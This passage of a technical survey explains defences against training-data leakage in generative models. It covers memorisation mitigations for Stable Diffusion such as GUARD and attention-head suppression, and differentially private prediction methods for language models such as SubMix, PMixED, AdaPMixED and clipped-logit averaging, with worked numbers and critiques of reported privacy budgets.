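With MAR, noise of only 0.001 reduced membership inference to 1%, the rate expected from guessing, and stopped dataset inference, with a relatively small loss of quality. Kowalczuk and colleagues argue that logits leak much more information than continuous tokens. An attacker with logits can read off the exact probability of the true token. With MAR, the attacker has to use the error of the diffusion module, which varies with random draws, to estimate how well the model predicts a token. Averaging 64 draws and tuning two other settings raised detection on MAR-H only from 2.2% to 3.4%, so there was very little signal for the noise to hide. The two noise scales also have different units,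 since one measures shifts in token values and the other shifts in logits. The result therefore does not show that such faint noise would protect a model that leaked heavily.

The researchers call their defence a heuristic. If the interface added fresh noise to every reply, an attacker could repeat a query 100 times and average the replies, which would cut the noise to a tenth. Choosing a different model may help more than adding noise, because MAR-H had a better FID than VAR-d30 and leaked far less without any defence.

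### How diffusion models work and copy

Developers train a diffusion model by adding noise to pictures and having a network predict that noise. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of about 50 steps. A text prompt influences the result through classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon_p$, and one with an empty prompt, $\epsilon_\emptyset$, and the software exaggerates the difference:

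$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\emptyset + s\,(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_\emptyset)$$

The guidance scale $s$ is often about 7.5. The prompt enters the network through cross-attention, which assigns each part of the picture a set of weights over the prompt's tokens.

Some prompts reliably make the model reproduce the training image they captioned. For these prompts, the difference between the two predictions is unusually large, and attention concentrates on a few "trigger" tokens. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) distinguishes verbatim memorisation, a near-identical copy, from template memorisation, where the image closely follows the original but some details vary.

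Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, describe the main sampling-time defences:

- Delayed guidance ignores the prompt at first and switches guidance on once the difference between the two predictions has fallen. Opposite guidance steers away from the prompt during those early steps.
- Starting-noise methods adjust the initial noise so that the prompt has less influence at the first step, or look for a starting point where the probability landscape is less sharply peaked.
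- Prompt perturbation inserts random tokens into the prompt. Another version adjusts the prompt's embedding, its numerical form, until the two predictions are closer together.
- Attention scaling removes attention from the padding and end-of-text tokens and shifts attention to the start token.

Researchers usually use the CLIP score to measure how well a generated image matches its prompt. CLIP is a pair of networks trained on captioned images to give an image and its caption similar vectors, and the score is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the prompt's. Zhao and colleagues measured a score of about 0.30 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open text-to-image model from 2022, on a sample of its training captions. Scores from different papers are not directly comparable because the prompts and scoring models vary.

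### GUARD: steering away from the copy

Zhao and colleagues developed a method called GUARD, which adds a second force to guidance:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\emptyset + s\,(\epsilon^{+}-\epsilon_\emptyset) - r\,(\epsilon^{-}-\epsilon_\emptyset)$$

Here $\epsilon^-$ is the ordinary prediction for the prompt, which leads towards the memorised picture, and $r$ sets how strongly the method pushes away from it. The safer target, $\epsilon^+$, is the prediction for the same prompt with reduced attention to the trigger tokens. Without $\epsilon^+$, pushing away from $\epsilon^-$ can make the picture incoherent.

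Suppose the prompt shifts the prediction by 4 units towards details of the memorised picture and 1 unit towards its general subject. With $s = 7.5$, ordinary guidance increases these shifts to 30 and 7.5. If reducing attention cuts the shift towards the details to 1 and leaves the other unchanged, GUARD with $r = 2$ gives 7.5 × 1 − 2 × 4 = −0.5 towards the details and 7.5 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 5.5 towards the subject. This removes the pull towards the copy but also weakens guidance towards the subject.

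The method finds the trigger tokens by recording the highest attention weight each token receives anywhere in the picture. It flags tokens more than three standard deviations above the average and multiplies their attention logits by a factor $\alpha$ before the softmax. If four tokens have logits of 6, 3, 3 and 2, the first gets 89% of the attention. With $\alpha = 0.5$, its logit falls to 3 and its share to 30%. The software repeats the check at every step.

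Checking each prompt separately matters because the triggers vary. In verbatim memorisation, the end-of-text token receives far more attention than with ordinary prompts. In the template cases that Zhao and colleagues examined, it received less attention than usual in the early steps, so a rule that always suppresses it can miss the real triggers.

They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts that it had strongly memorised, those with an SSCD score above 0.7. The prompt-agreement and FID columns are for verbatim cases:

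| Method | Similarity to training image, verbatim | Similarity, template | Prompt agreement (CLIP) | FID | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.346 | 243 | 7.6 |
| Random tokens in the prompt | 0.328 | 0.617 | 0.263 | 176 | 7.6 |
| Adjusted prompt embedding | 0.115 | 0.545 | 0.267 | 163 | 9.2 |
| Attention scaling | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.258 | 165 | 15.3 |
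| Adjusted starting noise | 0.191 | 0.479 | 0.256 | 167 | 12.1 |
| Reduced attention to triggers only | 0.109 | 0.530 | 0.282 | 165 | 7.8 |
| GUARD | 0.079 | 0.517 | 0.266 | 158 | 11.0 |

GUARD reduced the average similarity for verbatim copies almost to the 0.074 measured for ordinary prompts. Template copying was much harder to remove, and adjusting the starting noise worked better against it than GUARD did. An unprotected model returns the same few images for memorised prompts, and this lack of variety raises its FID, so the lower FID values with the defences do not mean that they made better pictures.

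These figures come from the settings that gave each method its lowest similarity while reducing prompt agreement by no more than roughly 15%. When Zhao and colleagues instead chose settings for the best prompt agreement, GUARD's verbatim similarity rose to 0.206, with a CLIP score of 0.299. Its template similarity rose to 0.667, not far below the 0.776 measured without protection.

### Suppressing a few attention heads

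Each attention layer has several heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel. Lian and colleagues found that memorised prompts strongly affect a few heads in the first layers. They score each head by comparing its attention map with the prompt, $A^c$, and with an empty prompt, $A^u$:

$$S = 1-\cos(A^c, A^u)$$

For Stable Diffusion 1.4, their method selects the three highest-scoring heads in each of the first four cross-attention layers. It does this once, at the first step. It then takes each selected head's output with the prompt, $H^c$, and without it, $H^u$, and removes the part of $H^c$ that lies along their difference $R = H^c - H^u$:

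$$\tilde H^c = H^c-\lambda\,\frac{\langle H^c,R\rangle}{\lVert R\rVert^2}\,R$$

If $H^c$ is (3, 1) and $H^u$ is (1, 1), then $R$ is (2, 0), and with $\lambda = 1$ the new output is (0, 1). The method leaves the second component unchanged but removes all of the first, including the 1 that was present without the prompt.

On 500 memorised prompts, this lowered average similarity from 0.512 to 0.158 and the CLIP score from 0.301 to 0.259. Suppressing heads in all 16 layers lowered similarity to 0.069, but the CLIP score dropped to 0.174. The choice of heads matters more than the projection. Setting the selected heads to zero gave the same similarity and a CLIP score of 0.248, while suppressing the three lowest-scoring heads in each layer had almost no effect on copying.

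Lian and colleagues ran each method at four strengths. The table gives the setting for each that brought similarity to between 0.15 and 0.20, along with the faults that they saw in example pictures:

| Method | Similarity | Prompt agreement (CLIP) | Seconds for 500 samples | Faults in example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens in the prompt | 0.191 | 0.239 | 2,765 | Irrelevant objects |
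| Adjusted prompt embedding | 0.187 | 0.253 | 1,490 | Irrelevant objects, some copying left |
| Attention scaling | 0.179 | 0.247 | 1,090 | Some copying left |
| Opposite guidance | 0.193 | 0.232 | 5,420 | Irrelevant objects |
| Starting noise, less prompt influence | 0.169 | 0.246 | 2,385 | Blur, lost texture, artefacts |
| Starting noise, less sharp landscape | 0.171 | 0.245 | 2,075 | Blur, artefacts, some copying left |
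| Head suppression | 0.158 | 0.259 | 1,115 | None reported |

Head suppression did best in this test, but its inventors chose the examples and judged the faults. The running times are not a reliable way to rank the methods. Attention scaling was the fastest method in this test but the slowest in the one by Zhao and colleagues. Inserting random tokens added no time in their test but was the second slowest method in this one. Neither method needs much extra computation in principle, so the differences probably come from the software.

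### Strengthening the prompt

Most of these defences weaken the prompt's influence, which is why the pictures match it less closely. In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) spread attention across neighbouring tokens in the early steps, then double the weight of the prompt's words and cut the weight of the padding after them to a tenth. They reason that a prompt describes many possible pictures, and its words can guide the model to one other than the memorised picture.

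On Stable Diffusion 1.4, one setting of this method had the same similarity score as a starting-noise method (0.2265) and a higher CLIP score (0.273 compared with 0.265). It also scored higher on ImageReward, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer (−0.24 compared with −0.35). The unprotected model scored −0.01, so the method still clearly reduced quality.

In the main version of the method, the protection came from changing the weights, not from spreading the attention. In a separate test, changing the weights without spreading the attention gave a similarity of 0.205, and adding the spreading raised the similarity slightly, to 0.209. The spreading mainly recovered quality, raising the CLIP score from 0.260 to 0.269.

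Joo and colleagues also tested whether weaker guidance alone explained the reduced copying, using a variant of their method that separates the strength of guidance from its direction. Changing only the strength lowered similarity from 0.547 to 0.499, and changing only the direction lowered it to 0.343. Turning down the guidance scale therefore cannot replace the whole intervention.

They then applied the settings chosen on Stable Diffusion to DeepFloyd IF, a model with a different text encoder, without further tuning. The share of pictures that matched a memorised template fell from 38.9% to 20.1%. The CLIP score fell from 0.305 to 0.284, and ImageReward from 0.40 to 0.11. These results are a better guide to what an operator could expect on a new model than results from settings tuned on the test prompts.

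### Treating only suspicious prompts

An operator can protect ordinary pictures from these side effects by treating only prompts that a detector flags. Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, detect memorised prompts before generation. They give the network pure noise and query it twice, once as if the noise level were high and once as if it were low. Their score adds the size of the guidance difference at high noise to its alignment with the empty-prompt prediction at low noise. To mitigate memorisation, they can also adjust the prompt's embedding to lower this score.

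With one starting noise per prompt, the detector found 93.5% of memorised prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 79.1% on version 2.0, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Checking ten prompts on version 1.4 took 1.1 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for the most accurate earlier method.

Detection rates depend heavily on the test. At the same false-positive rate, an older detector that uses only the size of the guidance difference found 89.6% of memorised prompts on version 1.4 in the comparison by Asthana and Belagiannis, but 34.3% in that by Lian and colleagues.

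Prompts that a detector misses get no protection. When Joo and colleagues used that older detector with a false-positive rate of 5%, average similarity fell from 0.549 to 0.348. It fell to 0.208 when they treated every prompt. Ordinary pictures were almost unaffected on average.

Some methods may not need a detector. Zhao and colleagues reduced attention to trigger tokens on 200 ordinary prompts and found no statistically significant change in quality. Lian and colleagues suppressed heads on 500 ordinary prompts, and the CLIP score and FID barely changed.

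### Known prompts and older models

All of these diffusion tests use prompts that researchers already knew to trigger copying, and most use Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, both from 2022. The results therefore do not show how well a defence handles memorised prompts that nobody has found, or how often ordinary users encounter such prompts. The choice of known prompts also affects the scores. Without a defence, similarity averaged only 0.524 across all 500 prompts in the standard set for version 1.4, because many of them are only weakly memorised. Including these prompts makes a defence's final score look better.

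There is little evidence on newer models. Zhao and colleagues found that only 39 of the 500 prompts gave a similarity above 0.3 on Stable Diffusion 3, and Lian and colleagues found 32. The model may have memorised other pictures that these prompts do not reveal, because the prompts came from attacks on older versions. On those 32 prompts, head suppression lowered similarity from 0.337 to 0.222, while inserting random tokens lowered it to 0.225. Head suppression, the more elaborate method, did better on prompt agreement, scoring 0.253 compared with 0.237.

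Average similarity can also be low even when an attacker would find copies by generating several pictures. At a moderate strength, the method by Joo and colleagues produced pictures with an average similarity of 0.363, yet 50% of batches of four contained at least one with a score above 0.5. A score for the whole picture can also miss a copied face or logo in a new scene.

The diffusion experiments measure copying but do not show whether the defences reduce membership inference. The experiments also assume that the operator controls generation, but an operator cannot control how people generate images after they download Stable Diffusion's public weights.

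## Proofs of differential privacy by mixing predictions

Most of the defences tested on tables, text and images have no formal guarantee. Private prediction provides one by applying differential privacy to a model's answers instead of to the model. The developer trains the model in the ordinary way, so its weights may contain memorised records. The software then randomises each answer enough to satisfy differential privacy.

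The guarantee does not cover the model weights. Every released token uses some of the privacy budget, and once the budget is gone, the operator has to stop answering or switch to a model that never saw the private data. All users who might pool their answers have to share one budget, because an attacker can open several accounts.

### Mixing with random tokens

Majmudar, Dupuy and colleagues give the simplest version in *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models* (Majmudar, Dupuy and colleagues, 2022). Let $q$ be the model's distribution over the next token and $u$ the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary the same probability. The software draws the next token from a mixture:

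$$q' = \lambda q + (1-\lambda)u$$

This is equivalent to sampling each token from the model with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise picking any token in the vocabulary at random.

The proof needs only the largest and smallest values that $q'$ can take. The model's own probability for a token lies between 0 and 1, so

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{|V|} \;\le\; q'_k \;\le\; \lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{|V|}$$

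Now take two models whose training data differ in one record. The probabilities that they give to the same token can differ at most by the ratio of the upper limit to the lower one. For an answer of $T$ tokens, these ratios multiply. Taking the logarithm gives the privacy budget:

$$\varepsilon = T\,\log\!\left(\frac{1+(|V|-1)\lambda}{1-\lambda}\right)$$

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and $\lambda = 0.5$, the privacy loss is about 11.9 for one token and about 2,380 for an answer of 200 tokens. To reduce the loss per token to 1, the operator would have to set $\lambda$ to about 0.00001. Roughly one token in 87,000 would then come from the model, and the rest would be random.

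The proof also requires the interface to hide the probabilities. An attacker who sees $q'$ and knows $\lambda$ can subtract the uniform part and recover $q$ exactly.

### What a budget of 50 to 60 means

Majmudar and colleagues tested the method on a model with about 2 billion parameters that fills in missing words. They hid 15% of the tokens in each of 125,000 examples from its training data and measured perplexity on the hidden tokens. At $\lambda = 0.7$, where ε was about 60, perplexity was more than 40% higher than without protection. At $\lambda = 0.2$, where ε was about 50, it was roughly 350% higher, and they call the model unusable. They conclude from the results at higher values of ε, up to about 80, that reasonable privacy is possible with little loss of performance.

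That conclusion is hard to accept, because at ε = 50 the bound allows an attacker's odds to grow by a factor of about $5 \times 10^{21}$, which can make a one-in-a-trillion suspicion practically certain. These budgets also cover very little text. At $\lambda = 0.6$ each token uses 12.3 of the budget, so the reported average of 59 is enough for about five hidden tokens per example.

Perplexity understates the damage from mixing. Every token keeps at least a share $\lambda$ of its original probability, so perplexity can rise by a factor of at most $1/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.7$ the increase is at most 43%, even though three tokens in ten are drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. In the test, the model also had the correct words around each gap. If it were writing a paragraph, each random token would become part of the context for everything after it.

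The protection against extraction is weak too. Suppose the model gives each token of a memorised five-token number a probability of 0.99. At $\lambda = 0.6$, the whole number still appears in about 7% of attempts, and an attacker who tries 50 times has a 98% chance of seeing it.

### A bound for any two models

The bound is so loose because the proof doesn't use the fact that the two models' training sets differ by only one record. The proof works for any two models with the same vocabulary, even if their training data have nothing in common. The bound therefore has to cover the case where one model gives a token probability 1 and the other gives it probability 0 at every position in the answer.

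Two models whose training data differ by one record usually give similar probabilities. If one gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the other 0.31, their mixtures at $\lambda = 0.5$ differ by a factor of 1.03, a privacy loss of 0.03 instead of 11.9. But a guarantee has to hold for every record, including one that a model has memorised word for word, so the operator cannot assume that the difference is small.

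Shrinking the vocabulary still leaves a large privacy loss. With 40 candidate tokens and $\lambda = 0.5$, each token adds 3.7 to $\varepsilon$, for a total of 743 over 200 tokens. The choice of candidates also must not depend on the private model. If removing a record pushed a token off the list, its probability would fall to zero and the ratio would be infinite.

One benefit of this generality is that the guarantee covers all of the model's training data, including the data from its original training. *DP-Fusion* (2025) notes that the analysis does not cover private text in the prompt. The same algebra would apply to that text, since it works for any two distributions, but the privacy budgets would be just as large.

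### Splitting the data between several models

A tighter proof has to limit how much one record can affect the answer. SubMix, PMixED and AdaPMixED do this by dividing the private data into separate parts. They start with a public model, which was not trained on the private data, and fine-tune a copy of it on each part. Each record can then influence only one of these copies, called experts, and the methods average the experts' predictions.

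Suppose one of 80 experts has memorised a patient's surname and gives it a probability of 99%, while the other 79 give it 10%. The average is 11.1% with that expert and 10% without it. The ratio is 1.11, so the privacy loss is about 0.1.

Averaging is not enough when the memorised token is rare. If the other 79 experts give the surname a probability of one in a million, the average is 1.2%, which is about 12,000 times higher than without the expert that memorised it. The privacy loss is then 9.4, nearly as much as under uniform mixing. This happens with text such as names and account numbers. All three methods therefore also move the experts' predictions towards the public model's prediction until the difference is small enough. The public model's tokens make sense in context, unlike the random tokens that uniform mixing adds.

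The methods measure that difference with the Rényi divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ and an order $\alpha$ above 1,

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{\log S}{\alpha-1}, \qquad S = \sum_x P(x)\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}$$

Ordinary differential privacy bounds the largest ratio between the two distributions, while this formula averages over all outputs. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the outputs with the largest ratios. The divergences of successive tokens add up, and another formula converts the total into an ordinary $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee.

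Rényi accounting gives a much lower total than simple addition when each token leaks little. If the worst-case privacy loss is at most 0.1 per token, simple addition gives a total of 100 for 1,000 tokens, while Rényi accounting gives about 20 when δ is one in 100,000. It does not make the guarantee for uniform mixing useful, because it lowers the total by almost nothing when the loss from a single token is 11.9.

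### SubMix

*Submix* (Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) splits each part of the data in half again and trains one model on each half. The two models have probably learned a general pattern if their predictions are similar, but one of them may have memorised something if they disagree. For each token, *Submix* finds the largest mixing weight at which the two models' predictions, each mixed with the public model's, stay within a set divergence of each other. It averages these weights over all the parts and uses the result to mix the whole ensemble's predictions with the public model's.

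The software then calculates how much the final distribution would change if each part were removed, and subtracts that amount from the part's budget. Once any part's budget runs out, the system uses only the public model to answer questions. Questions for which these changes are small use little of the budget, so the system can answer more of them.

Tests of SubMix used GPT-2 and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million tokens. The public model had a perplexity of 37.5 and the ordinary fine-tuned model 20.0. SubMix reached 26.9 over 1,024 tokens at a reported ε of 2, which preserves about 61% of the gain from fine-tuning.

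The reported privacy budget of 2 is a Rényi divergence of order 2. The paper's conversion formula adds 11.5 when δ is one in 100,000, so the budget is about 13.5 in the usual ε and δ terms. The point at which SubMix stops also reveals something about the private data, and accounting for that leak raises the Rényi figure from 2 to between 8.9 and 13.5 before conversion. The underlying guarantee, which the paper calls operational privacy, applies only to the operator's actual dataset and the way it is divided.

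In a separate test, SubMix stopped attacks at a privacy budget far too large for the theorem to guarantee useful protection. Ginart and colleagues trained models on sentences that each contained a random two- to five-digit number. When asked for a number, an unprotected model returned one of the secret numbers at least 90% of the time. SubMix prevented this at a Rényi budget of 100.

### The PMixED algorithm

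Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, wanted a guarantee that an operator can fix in advance. Their method, PMixED, divides the private data into $N$ parts and trains one expert on each. The operator chooses a total budget and the number of tokens $T$ that it must cover. For each token, the software does the following:

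1. It selects each expert at random with probability $s$. If it selects none, the public model answers alone.
2. For each selected expert $i$, it finds the largest weight $\lambda_i$ at which the mixture $\bar p_i = \lambda_i p_i + (1-\lambda_i)p_0$ stays within a Rényi divergence of $\beta\alpha$ from the public distribution $p_0$, measured in both directions.
3. It averages the mixtures and draws a token from the result.

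The proof compares the average over all $N$ experts with the average after removing one of them. Every mixture lies within $\beta\alpha$ of the public model, so a version of the triangle inequality puts the removed expert within $4\beta\alpha$ of the average of the others. The removed expert contributes only $1/N$ of the full average, which limits the loss for one token to

$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\!\left(\frac{N-1+e^{4\beta\alpha(\alpha-1)}}{N}\right)$$

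The operator picks the largest $\beta$ that keeps this below the total Rényi budget divided by $T$. Selecting experts at random reduces the privacy loss further, because an attacker cannot know whether a given expert took part.

The default settings are ε = 8, a δ of one in 100,000, $\alpha = 3$, 80 experts and 1,024 tokens. These convert to a Rényi budget of about 3.2, or 0.0031 per token. Without random selection, the limit $\beta\alpha$ is about 0.051. A single expert would have to stay within 0.0031, so the ensemble lets each expert move about 16 times further from the public model.

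Here is the effect of a limit of 0.051 on two tokens, if the other tokens keep their relative probabilities:

| Token | Public model | Expert | Largest mixing weight | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word, typical of the private data | 40% | 60% | 0.46 | 49% |
| Memorised surname | 0.01% | 99% | 0.001 | 0.1% |

The mixture keeps almost half of the expert's adjustment to the common word but nearly eliminates the memorised surname. It would also nearly eliminate a rare drug name that every expert had learned legitimately. *Optimal Domain-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) makes the related criticism that where the public model puts most of its probability on a few tokens, a fixed public distribution can force the mixture close to it and waste what the private models have learned.

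The limit also partly protects text that appears in many parts of the data. If every expert has memorised the surname, PMixED still keeps each expert's predictions close to the public model's. SubMix compares the private models only with each other, so it does not suppress text that they have all memorised.

### PMixED's results and its query limit

With GPT-2 on WikiText-103, the public model had a perplexity of 38.63, PMixED 31.95 and the ordinary fine-tuned model 25.11. PMixED therefore kept about half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Its perplexity was about one point lower than that of a model trained with DP-SGD at the same ε, and about three points lower on a second dataset, One Billion Word.

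The comparison understates PMixED's protection in one respect. DP-SGD protected single sequences of 512 tokens, whereas PMixED's guarantee covers a whole part of the data, here about 11,500 such sequences. But PMixED's results apply to only 1,024 tokens in total, or roughly 750 English words, while the DP-SGD model can answer questions indefinitely.

Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens increased perplexity by 1.6. At privacy budgets between 2 and 4, PMixED's performance approached that of the public model. The proof covers only sampling from the full distribution, and Flemings and colleagues warn that top-k, top-p or greedy decoding could leak more. Operators therefore cannot use these settings, which normally keep unlikely tokens out of the text, and keep the proven guarantee.

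Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, tested PMixed over much longer use at an ε of about 1. They measured how much of the ensemble's gain in next-token accuracy remained under the privacy protection. PMixed's original software converts ε into a Rényi budget, and they also tried a more generous reading that skips this conversion.

| Tokens answered | Gain preserved, original conversion | Gain preserved, generous reading | Answered by the public model alone, original conversion |
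|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 56% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 37% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 19% | 86% |
| 100,000 | 3% | 8% | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 3% | 98% |

As the number of tokens grows, each one gets a smaller share of the budget. The best settings then select experts so rarely that nearly all the predictions come from the public model. The private data had only 2,048 articles, which limited the test to 32 experts. PMixED did best with all 32, so it might do better on a bigger dataset.

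### AdaPMixED: measuring the loss of each token

PMixED assumes the worst-case privacy loss for every token, even when the experts and the public model agree and removing an expert would change almost nothing. *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) introduces AdaPMixED, which calculates the actual loss instead. For each token, AdaPMixED removes one expert at a time, computes the divergence between the averages with and without that expert, and uses the largest value as the privacy loss.

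AdaPMixED also screens each query before using the experts in full. It mixes a very small share of the experts' predictions into the public distribution, keeps the public model's most probable tokens and adds random noise. If the result is too far from the public distribution, AdaPMixED uses the public model alone. This is meant to save privacy budget on queries where the experts' predictions would have to be diluted almost completely anyway.

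A test on 9,728 tokens from WikiText-103 separated the two changes:

| Method | ε | Perplexity | Tokens screened out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMixED | 4.399 | 38.07 | 0 |
| PMixED with screening | 4.139 | 38.15 | 716 |
| Measured loss only | 0.960 | 31.42 | 0 |
| AdaPMixED (measured loss and screening) | 0.924 | 31.75 | 1,026 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from measuring the loss. The conversion from Rényi divergence accounts for 0.450 of the 0.960, and the tokens account for the remaining 0.510. Screening reduced the tokens' share by about 7%, although it sent 10.5% of the tokens to the public model. Sending the same number of tokens chosen at random would be expected to reduce it more.

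This is because the experts' share in the screening step is one in 10,000, so they can shift any token's probability by at most 0.0001. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, which is 100 times larger. The screen therefore uses almost none of the privacy budget, but it can hardly detect whether the experts disagree with the public model.

Across 99,840 tokens, AdaPMixED had an ε of 5.248 on WikiText-103, and its perplexity was nearly 2.5 points lower than DP-SGD's at ε = 8. On One Billion Word, its ε was 3.186 and its perplexity was 5 points lower than DP-SGD's. PMixED did no better than the public model across that many tokens.

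Unlike PMixED's, these values of ε depend on the private data, so the operator learns them only after releasing the answers and cannot promise them beforehand. Publishing the value leaks information, and so does stopping when it reaches a preset limit. Flemings and colleagues suggest adding noise to the value before releasing it. The measured privacy loss also cannot be combined with the reduction in privacy loss from selecting experts at random, so AdaPMixED runs every expert for every token. Even 99,840 tokens is only about the length of a novel, and a busy chatbot would produce that many very quickly.

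### Hiding membership and hiding content

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani developed an alternative that preserved 98% of its gain even over a million tokens. It trains 128 models on overlapping halves of the private data and secretly picks one to answer. All the models vote on each token, and the software adds noise only where they disagree. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani compared it with PMixED at settings where both methods guarantee that membership inference succeeds at most 73% of the time. But their guarantee assumes that the attacker initially knows nothing about which half was picked. Differential privacy does not require this assumption, and they acknowledge that it is the stronger guarantee.

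Their method can also hide membership without hiding the text. In one test, they made each model predict a secret token if its half of the data contained a certain record. With enough noise, an attacker could not tell whether the chosen model had been trained on that record. The system still produced the secret token about half the time in either case, because half of the models voted for it.

With PMixED, only one expert is trained on a secret that appears in a single record. If ε is small, the system is therefore only slightly more likely to produce the secret than it would be without that record. The guarantee is weaker for a secret that appears in several people's records, because removing one record leaves the other copies in place.

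### The cost compared with private training

DP-SGD uses its whole privacy budget during training, so the operator can then publish the weights and answer any number of questions with any sampling settings. However, training a useful model this way takes a lot of computation. Ginart and colleagues found that one pass over the data with DP-SGD barely improved on the public model at a small ε, and ten passes improved on it modestly. In the PMixED experiments, DP-SGD took 20 passes over WikiText-103, compared with 15 for PMixED's experts and three for ordinary fine-tuning.

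Private prediction moves much of the computation to the time of use, although uniform mixing adds almost none. Ginart and colleagues estimate that SubMix needs about eight times the resources of a single model. PMixED selects an average of 2.4 of its 80 experts per token, while AdaPMixED ran up to 100 in the main tests. Each expert adds a small set of weights to the shared public model, 0.11% of its size in PMixED, so the ensemble fits on one graphics processor. When Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani ran their 128 models together in this way, generation was five times slower than with one model. An operator can change the privacy settings without retraining, which is not possible with DP-SGD.

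As with private fine-tuning, the guarantee does not cover the public model's original training data. In these experiments, that is the GPT-2 data that Carlini and colleagues partly extracted. The ensemble methods also require the operator to fine-tune dozens of models, so a customer with access only to a finished commercial model cannot use them. For private examples in a prompt, *Differentially Private In-context Learning via Sampling Few-shot Mixed with Zero-shot Outputs* (2025) avoids fine-tuning by mixing predictions made with and without the examples.

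The query limit matters less when the operator wants a fixed amount of synthetic text. *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2024) uses private prediction for this purpose, and anyone can reuse the resulting text without further privacy loss. Ponomareva and colleagues still expect private fine-tuning to produce the best synthetic text when there is enough data and computing power. According to Google Research's *Generating synthetic data with differentially private LLM inference*, private fine-tuning has a large fixed cost and high minimum data requirements, which smaller projects can avoid by using private prediction.

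## Proofs of differential privacy by clipping and averaging logits

SubMix and PMixED require dozens of fine-tuned models. An operator who wants synthetic text can avoid the fine-tuning by putting private documents in the prompts of an ordinary model. A hospital, for example, could show the model a discharge summary and ask for a similar one about a fictional patient. If the prompt contains only one summary, the model might copy details from it. Private methods therefore run the model on many prompts, each with a different document, and combine the predictions into one text.

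As with the ensemble methods, the guarantee covers only the private documents, here those in the prompts, and not the model's pre-training data.

### Why sampling can already be private

At each step, the software has one set of logits $u_i$ from each of $B$ documents. It clips every logit to the range from $-C$ to $C$, averages over the documents and samples at temperature $\tau$:

$$p(y) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\bar u(y)}{\tau}\right), \qquad \bar u(y) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathrm{clip}_C\big(u_i(y)\big)$$

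Sampling a token from the softmax of the averaged logits is an instance of the exponential mechanism, a standard way to choose one item from a list privately. The mechanism scores each item using the private data and picks an item with a probability that grows exponentially with its score. In this case, the items are tokens and the scores are the averaged logits. Language models already sample from a softmax, which provides the randomness the mechanism requires, so the method needs no further noise.

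The privacy of the choice depends on the sensitivity, the most that any score can change when one document changes. Replacing a document with an empty string can move its clipped logit at most from one end of the range to the other, so the average moves by at most $2C/B$. With $C = 10$ and $B = 100$, the sensitivity is 0.2.

Suppose a surname appears in only one of the 100 documents. That document gives it a clipped logit of 10, and the others give it −10. The average is −9.8 instead of −10, which multiplies the surname's odds relative to an unaffected token by only 1.22. With averaged probabilities, that one document could make a rare surname thousands of times more likely. Averaging logits works like taking a geometric mean of probabilities, so a token becomes likely only if most of the documents support it.

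The limit $C$ cannot be very small. With $C = 1$, all the logits are within 2 of each other. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, even a token that every document makes certain would then have a probability of at most about 0.02%, and the text would be gibberish.

Amin and colleagues reduce this distortion by shifting each document's logits before clipping, so that the largest equals $C$. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the shift does not affect the token probabilities. With $C = 10$, plain clipping turns logits of 35, 33, 20 and 5 into 10, 10, 10 and 5, which erases the differences between the top three tokens. Shifting first gives 10, 8, −5 and −10, and only the last token changes relative to the others. Without the shift, they needed a $C$ twice as large to avoid distortion.

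### Adding up the loss over a text

At a temperature of 1, one document can raise a token's logit by 0.2 and lower all the others by 0.2. The token's probability can therefore change by a factor of at most $e^{0.4}$, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.4 per token. Adding up the per-token values gives an $\varepsilon$ of 80 for a text of 200 tokens.

Zero-concentrated differential privacy gives a lower total. A procedure satisfies it with parameter $\rho$ if the Rényi divergence between its outputs with and without a given document is at most $\rho\alpha$ for every order $\alpha$ above 1. The values of $\rho$ for successive tokens add up. For the exponential mechanism with sensitivity $\Delta$, the loss per token is

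$$\rho_{\text{token}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right)^2$$

In the example, this is 0.02 per token and 4 for 200 tokens. A standard formula converts the total into an ordinary guarantee:

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho\,\ln(1/\delta)}$$

With a $\delta$ of one in a million, $\varepsilon$ is about 18.9. A tighter conversion lowers it only to 17.9. At 18.9, the bound allows an attacker's odds to grow by a factor of about 160 million, so the theorem guarantees very little privacy in this case.

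An operator can instead start from the budget and solve for the temperature. For $T$ tokens and a total of $\rho$,

$$\tau = \frac{2C}{B}\sqrt{\frac{T}{2\rho}}$$

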